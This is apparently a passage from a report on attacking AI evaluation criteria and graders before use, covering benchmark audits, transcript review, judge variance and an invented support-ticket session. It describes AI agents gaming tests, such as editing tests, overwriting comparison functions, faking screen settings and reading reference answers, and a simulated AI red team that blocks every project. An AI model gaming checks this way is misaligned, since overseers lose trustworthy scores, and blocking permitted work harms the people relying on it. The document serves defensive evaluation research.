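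LMArena's main defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its highest score from testing. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this misses the point, because a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored best. If the published score came only from votes cast after the company had made its choice, it wouldn't be inflated by luck in testing, but companies would still get unequal numbers of attempts and some results would stay hidden. Publishing the number of versions each company had tested would take LMArena little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

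### Which stories get told

An account written after the event makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Epoch AI's side note now looks prescient, but engineers write many side notes about things that might go wrong, and nobody goes back to the ones that came to nothing. To find out whether its hunches are any good, a team would have to write them all down before the results arrive, then count how many proved right.

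The organisations also have reasons to report selectively. Sakana and OpenAI published their accounts after outsiders or users had seen the problem, when silence would probably have looked worse. An evaluator such as CAISI or METR can gain credit by finding that a model cheated, even on the evaluator's own test, whereas a company that has advertised a score can only be hurt by such a finding. This may be why the two evaluators looked for cheating and reported small numbers as well as large ones. For the same reason, the companies' accounts probably leave out many loopholes that raised a score slightly and that no outsider noticed.

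The sample also overrepresents dramatic incidents. When an agent reaches outside its test environment, somebody is likely to write it up because it is a security matter. People seldom write up a rubric that gives full marks to a mediocre answer, although it may affect more decisions.

The largest omission from these accounts is loopholes that people caught in time. If an engineer attacks a draft criterion and fixes the problems they find, there is no incident to explain and usually nothing to publish. The accounts therefore cover teams that didn't look for loopholes or looked in the wrong place, and readers can't tell how many other teams succeeded. SWE-bench is a partial exception, because it restores its tests before scoring. Somebody had considered that agents might edit the tests, and there is evidence that the precaution worked only because CAISI counted the failed attempts. CAISI (2025)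 asks other evaluators to look for cheating and share what they find. If they also shared the attacks that failed against their criteria, other teams could learn which defences work.

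## Procedures for attacking a criterion before it is used

A team can attack a draft criterion in an afternoon, before the team has any scores to defend. A few laboratories and evaluators routinely do something like this and have published their instructions. Most of the instructions are based on experience, and few organisations have measured whether following them catches loopholes that would otherwise be missed.

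### A worked session

In an invented example, a company wants an AI agent to handle customer support tickets. Its draft criterion requires the agent to close 85% of its tickets without the customer reopening them. Customers have seven days to reopen a ticket. The score leaves out any ticket that the agent passes to a human.

The engineer who wrote the criterion meets a member of the support staff and an engineer from another team who can read the scoring code. A fourth person leads. The leader announces that a useless agent has just scored 95% without breaking a stated rule, and the others spend ten minutes writing down, alone, how it might have done so. The leader collects the lists, which include these attacks:

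- Close every ticket unread, because many customers will give up.
- Reply "We'll have an answer for you in eight days" and close the ticket, so that the customer is still waiting when the seven days run out.
- Tell unhappy customers to open a new ticket. The agent can then close that one too, and count it as another success.
- Answer the password resets and pass everything else to a human.
- Refund anybody who complains.

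One list also contains "customers may not trust it". The leader asks what an agent could do to pass the criterion and still deserve that complaint, and sets the item aside when nobody can think of anything.

The do-nothing baseline is an agent that closes every ticket unread. The team can't test this on real customers, but last spring a software fault closed 1,000 tickets before anyone had read them, and customers reopened only 100. The baseline would therefore score 90% and pass.

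The team then scores honest work, using 200 tickets that two experienced members of staff handled last year. The staff passed 36 of these to specialists such as the fraud team, as company policy requires. Customers reopened 23 of the other 164, which gives a score of 86%. The criterion therefore ranks good staff below an agent that does nothing. The support worker explains that 19 of the 23 customers had only written back to say thank you, which reopens a ticket automatically.

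Under the team's new rule, a support worker who doesn't know who handled the tickets will read a random sample of 200 and decide whether each customer got a solution that company policy allows. At least 85% must pass. A second ticket about the same problem counts as part of the original one, and handing a ticket over to a human counts as a failure. The experienced staff score 80% under this rule, because they solved 160 tickets and handed over 36. The team changes the rule again so that handing over a ticket counts as a success when policy requires it.

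| Who handles the tickets | Draft criterion | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that closes everything unread | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| An agent that answers password resets and passes on the rest | 100% | 15% | 33% |
| Experienced staff | 86% | 80% | 98% |

(Six of the 200 tickets needed no reply, which is why the unread agent still gets 3%. Thirty were password resets.)

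The second revision also has a loophole. The support worker reads the agent's notes, so an agent could write "customer confirmed by phone that this is fixed" on every ticket. The team will have to give the support worker the customer's account history instead, then attack the rule again. The new rule also requires somebody to spend ten hours reading for every version of the agent, at three minutes a ticket. The draft criterion took no staff time to apply, which was probably why the engineer chose it.

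### Who does the attacking

Authors can do some of this themselves. Under METR's *Desiderata* for people who write tasks for its tests of AI agents, task scores run from 0 to 1, and a very incompetent agent should not be able to score above 0.1. METR also shows how to repair tasks that an agent could pass by luck. A blind guess at a yes-or-no digital forensics puzzle is right half the time, so METR suggests having the agent find a random ten-character string instead.

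In *Implementation*, METR asks authors to write automated tests for each task. These tests may submit a partial or incorrect solution and check that it gets the correct score. A team that saves its attacks as tests can rerun them whenever somebody edits the grader.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives more guidance on testing graders with correct answers than on testing them with cheats. It recommends writing a reference solution for every task, which proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer. It also recommends making graders resistant to cheating, but doesn't describe how to search for cheats.

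Anthropic advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it shouldn't, which is more useful against loopholes. When its staff wrote tests of web search, they included questions that the model should answer from its own knowledge. If every question had needed a search, a model that searched for everything would have looked excellent.

METR usually wants a second person to try the task before it will pay the author. METR's *Quality Assurance* says this tester should be skilled in the subject, know nothing about the task except its instructions, and have the same resources as an agent. METR hopes these runs will expose loopholes as well as missing files and other bugs. But the tester's job is to complete the task, and a loophole doesn't get in an honest tester's way as a missing file does.

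METR has a shorter procedure for tasks that somebody has already validated, such as old homework assignments. The task author submits several solutions, ideally including an invalid one, a partly correct one and the best available, and checks each score. This seems more likely than the longer procedure to expose a lax grader. A tester could combine the two by completing the task honestly and then spending half an hour trying to pass it dishonestly. METR gives no figures on what either procedure catches.

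The best evidence concerns AI attackers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* used a fairly weak model to attack and repair the graders for 102 command-line tasks, then tested the results against a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which was told to cheat and could read the grading code. Opus 5 succeeded in 99% of trials against the original graders and 63% against the repaired ones. When the weak attacker could not read the code during the repairs, Opus 5 still succeeded in 91% of trials.

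This supports letting the attacker see exactly how the scoring works, as the second engineer could in the invented session. It also shows how much a weak attacker can miss, since Opus 5 still won most of the time. The attackers and repairers were all AI models, so the figures don't show how well a human colleague would do with the same access.

### When to attack

METR's *Specification* encourages task authors to send in a written description of each task, including how they will score it, for comments at least once before they start building. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks written by volunteers, similarly asked contributors to version 3.0 to get a maintainer's approval for an idea before turning it into a task. These recommendations come without evidence that they work, but the audits give an indirect reason to follow them, because the loopholes that survived repair mostly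 came from early choices about where the grader runs.

Anthropic also recommends starting early, with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. It warns that a team that waits will have to infer its success criteria from a live system. The team may then define success as whatever the system already does.

The evidence is better for attacking again after each repair. In the experiment with Opus 5, the researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then repairing the grader once, with the same checks that honest solutions still passed. Opus 5 succeeded against those graders in 83% of trials, compared with 63% after up to 15 rounds of attack and repair.

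A bug-fix task in Astropy, a library for astronomers, shows what the extra rounds did. The attacker disabled a function that the grader used to compare answers, so the repairer wrote a separate one. The attacker then overwrote that function while the tests were running, and the repairer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. The attacker later made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The single repair had left the original comparison function in place, and Opus 5 beat that version of the grader in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the version from repeated rounds.

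Nobody has run a comparable trial of repeating the attack for each new model, but the case for it is strong. Rajan's newer attacker found more than twice as many faults in the same tests as an older one. Somebody has to be responsible for repeating the attack, though. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that the best was for dedicated teams to own the shared evaluation software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. If the dedicated teams were also responsible for the attacks, there would at least be someone to receive a warning like the Epoch AI engineer's side note.

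### Reading transcripts as a habit

Several organisations now routinely read transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to work in at least 30% of its attempts. It entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

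That fault was serious, but it made a model look worse than it was. The institute's staff had first read a sample of failed runs, much as most of the developers using EvalGen looked at rejected answers. They also checked for runs so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the grader must have been broken, and found none.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations, gives better advice on where to look. It suggests reading runs from every score category, including runs that only just passed. It also flags successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A loophole could produce any of these patterns.

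The guide gives no measure of how many faults this finds, but it describes a method that failed. To find refusals, the researchers searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but they missed many that were worded differently. A search for "cheat" would probably miss most loopholes for the same reason.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a short 2026 post, says that CAISI contributed lessons to this guide from its own search for cheating. The post also recommends Inspect Scout, a free program for searching transcripts that the UK institute built with Meridian Labs, so small teams can copy the practice without writing their own software. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists flaws that such a search can reveal, including agents that access the reference answers and agents that list every possible answer,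 hoping one will match.

Reading transcripts of successful runs can also keep a team from overstating an improvement. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic employee, was about to report a large improvement in a new model. The transcripts showed that the model had started limiting how many results its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra repaired the defect. This is a single story on the blog of a company that sells evaluation tools, but it shows why teams need to check good results before reporting them.

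Transcripts can reveal only the loopholes that some model has already used. A team therefore needs to read transcripts of trial runs before release, and some of those runs should come from a model told to cheat.

A sample of ordinary answers is not enough either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgement on a representative sample. Such a sample would probably miss worthless answers that honest agents almost never produce, so adding the attacks from a review session would help. The guidance expressly does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests, although they would have the best chance to attack a test while building it.

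### What Terminal-Bench's reviewers missed

Terminal-Bench's tasks were reviewed unusually openly and have since been attacked by auditors, so the review can be compared with the attacks. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes the checks on version 1.0 as unsatisfactory. One task involved downloading a video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. For version 2.0, people and language models checked every task extensively.

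In the audit of five benchmarks, models gamed 22% of the tasks without seeing the grading code, but in Terminal-Bench 2.0 they gamed 47 of the 89 tasks, or 53%. A careful review can therefore leave loopholes in half the tasks. The higher figure doesn't show that the review made things worse, because the other benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks. BenchJack, which could read the code, gamed every Terminal-Bench task it tried.

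The reviewers may have been looking for a different kind of fault. The video task was unfair to honest agents, and a reviewer can find that sort of problem by asking whether a task is clear and solvable. Asking this won't show whether a grader is easy to fool. In a task from another benchmark in the same audit, agents had to set up a virtual screen that could show pictures at three sizes. Some instead replaced the program that reports the screen's settings with a script that printed the three sizes. They could have done this even if the task's instructions were clear.

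Bercovich has reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench since August 2025 and argues from that experience, in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), that most people write tasks the way they write prompts, which are meant to help the model succeed. They repeat themselves, add hints and imagine the model doing what they want. Bercovich thinks this habit causes many of the faults in submitted tasks, including loopholes, and that growing demand for evaluations adds pressure to release tasks without attacking them. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it fits the experiments in which testers mostly checked what a specification described.

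Terminal-Bench's process has since become more adversarial. Bercovich wrote a program that tells an agent to cheat on every proposed task, so that reviewers can see which tasks are vulnerable before accepting them. The 53% figure is for tasks that the project accepted before these runs began, so it doesn't measure how well the runs work. Bercovich, who also took part in the audit, doesn't report how many proposed tasks the runs have stopped.

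According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community comments. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench published its repairs and its decision on whether each reported fault was real. An AI judge now checks every passing run submitted to the leaderboard for cheating, and developers can challenge its findings.

Reviewing tasks one at a time can't fix a flaw they all share. Bercovich prefers to give agents unrestricted control of the machine, because struggling with permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. BenchJack counts excessive permissions as a flaw. These positions are compatible if the grader runs on another machine and receives only the files it needs, as in the repair experiment. Without that separation, Opus 5's success rate against the repaired graders was 93% instead of 63%.

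### Paying and protecting the attackers

METR paid people to write tasks, and in most cases an author qualified only with a documented test of the task by another person. METR's *Introduction* offered $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task, so an eight-hour task would earn $2,400. METR paid out more than $100,000 before it stopped taking submissions in November 2024.

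Making payment depend on a test removes the author's incentive to skip it, but doesn't give anyone an incentive to find a loophole. METR let the author and tester divide the money as they liked. If the tester's share depends on METR accepting the task, a loophole delays the money for both of them. The outside red-teamers in China faced similar pressure to let the defenders win. A fixed fee, plus a bonus that METR paid to the tester alone for each loophole, would have given the tester a better reason to look for loopholes.

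Terminal-Bench relies more on giving people credit. Its announcement of version 4.0 thanks the people who reported faults as well as those who wrote and repaired tasks. Bercovich began as a contributor who knew little about benchmarks and became an official reviewer. Publishing what happened to each report may matter as much as the thanks, since many employees keep quiet because they think speaking up will change nothing. This doesn't show that credit leads people to find more loopholes, and credit may not work inside a company where reporting a fault delays a manager's launch.

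### A contest or a shared search

People who favour attacking criteria disagree about the spirit in which to do it. Bercovich says that benchmarks should be adversarial and must resist cheating whether or not the models under test follow the rules. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to treating red-teaming as a contest to collect as many "gotcha" flags as possible. They see it as a blameless joint effort to find out what the team did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world.

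The paper also recommends that red-teaming start much earlier than most AI red-teaming does. Before anyone designs a system, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI and what a good result would look like. People from law, policy and the affected trade should take part, because engineers won't see every kind of failure. The paper bases these recommendations on the history of military and security exercises and doesn't test them.

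A contest has a large advantage for testing an evaluation criterion because somebody can check who won, for example by checking whether the attack that closed every ticket unread scores above 85%. The question "What could lead to failure?" is closer to the questions that mostly produced doubt in the trials of exercises, whereas the cheating exam produced specific attacks.

But a contest doesn't test whether the goal is right. The engineers could have spent all day finding ways to close tickets dishonestly without asking whether the company should be trying to close tickets. Perhaps most tickets came from one confusing page on its website, and the best result would be fewer tickets. Majumdar and colleagues' question about what good looks like could reveal this, and a support worker is more likely to know the answer than an engineer.

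Much of the disagreement disappears if reviewers compete against the grader rather than its author. In the invented session, the leader said that a useless agent had passed and did not ask whose fault it was, and the author wrote attacks along with everyone else. No trial has compared this format with a purely competitive or a purely cooperative review, so a team whose sessions turn into arguments can change it.

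### The judge is a player too

Somebody also has to decide whether an attack has worked. This is easy when a program gives the score, but when a person or an AI model does, the judge's habits become part of the criterion.

War games have had this problem for two centuries, because an umpire decides whether, say, an attack on a bridge succeeds, and the players have to accept the result. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies this experience to AI evaluation, starting from an argument by Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in war games. He argues that the umpire is the dominant player rather than a neutral controller, because whoever decides what each move achieves controls the reality that everyone else sees.

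Epstein tested how much the umpire's freedom matters, using 378 actions from nine computer-run games. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the umpire turned them into a target, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed only how the umpire set the target. Rerunning the same AI judge changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when the judge could adjust a target from the rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the target itself. Switching to a different judge model added only about 3 percentage points to the changes from a rerun, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

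Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the number of successes changed by only eight. An evaluation team that compared two graders by their overall pass rates could therefore conclude that the graders agreed when they disagreed on many answers.

Epstein measured whether judges were consistent, but a consistent judge can be wrong every time. The games also differ from grading an AI system's work against a rubric, and Epstein says the comparison has been argued for but not yet demonstrated. Still, a team can easily grade each attack several times. If a worthless answer passes one run in five, an agent with five tries has a good chance of getting through. In the invented session, two support workers could read the same 50 tickets to see how often they disagree.

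War-game handbooks also recommend recording the reason for every ruling, rotating the umpires and having someone attack the rulings. Epstein adds that someone who didn't write the rubric should audit the rulings. The experiment didn't test these practices, but they would stop a criterion's author from being the only judge of whether an attack on it counts.

### Too strict, for show, or never finished

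Closing loopholes tends to make a criterion reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with software that constrained the model less, it scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from each change. It generally advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid methods that nobody expected.

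The repair experiment measures this drawback more clearly. With checks to protect honest solutions, Opus 5 could still solve the tasks honestly in 91% of trials. Without those checks, honest success fell by about 20 points, to 71%, while cheating fell by less than six points, from 63% to 58%.

Rerunning known good answers doesn't catch every fault in a repair. One proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but didn't send the grader a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The researchers caught this because they also had a model solve the task from scratch after each repair. The team in the invented session could run a similar check by having another staff member handle some new tickets.

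Reviews can also become a formality, which Majumdar and colleagues say happens when nobody follows up the findings. They want organisations to record each problem, decide how serious it is, repair it and check that the repair hasn't caused another. For a criterion, the record could list each attack with its score before and after the repair. A list of twelve failed attacks is harder to fake than a form marked "no loopholes found", but people can pad the list with weak attacks, so somebody still has to read it.

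The opposite danger is a critic who blocks everything. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), AI models ran an imaginary company from 1990 to 2040, with other roles advising it and a red team attacking its plans. In one of four runs, the red team gave every project a numerical condition for stopping it, such as fewer than three out of ten support managers confirming that a problem kept recurring. The board adopted all the conditions, and the company spent fifty simulated years on small trials without ever building a product.

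It also got the highest average score of the four in the eras that Ghosh's setup graded against real history. The rubric rewarded discipline and penalised plans that seemed to rely on hindsight, but it had no criterion for whether the company had reached the profitable part of its market. Ghosh had in effect run something close to a do-nothing baseline on the rubric.

This was a single run, and the same model played the company, the red team and the judge, so it can't show how often human critics paralyse a team. But an evaluation team could easily make the same mistake by rewarding its reviewers for every criterion they stop. Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations don't have to deal with every risk a red team finds. Reviewers could have the right to demonstrate an attack and have it recorded, while someone else decides whether to repair the criterion or use it with a warning.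 The support company could decide ten hours of reading per version is too much and check 50 tickets instead, as long as it publishes the larger margin of error with the score.
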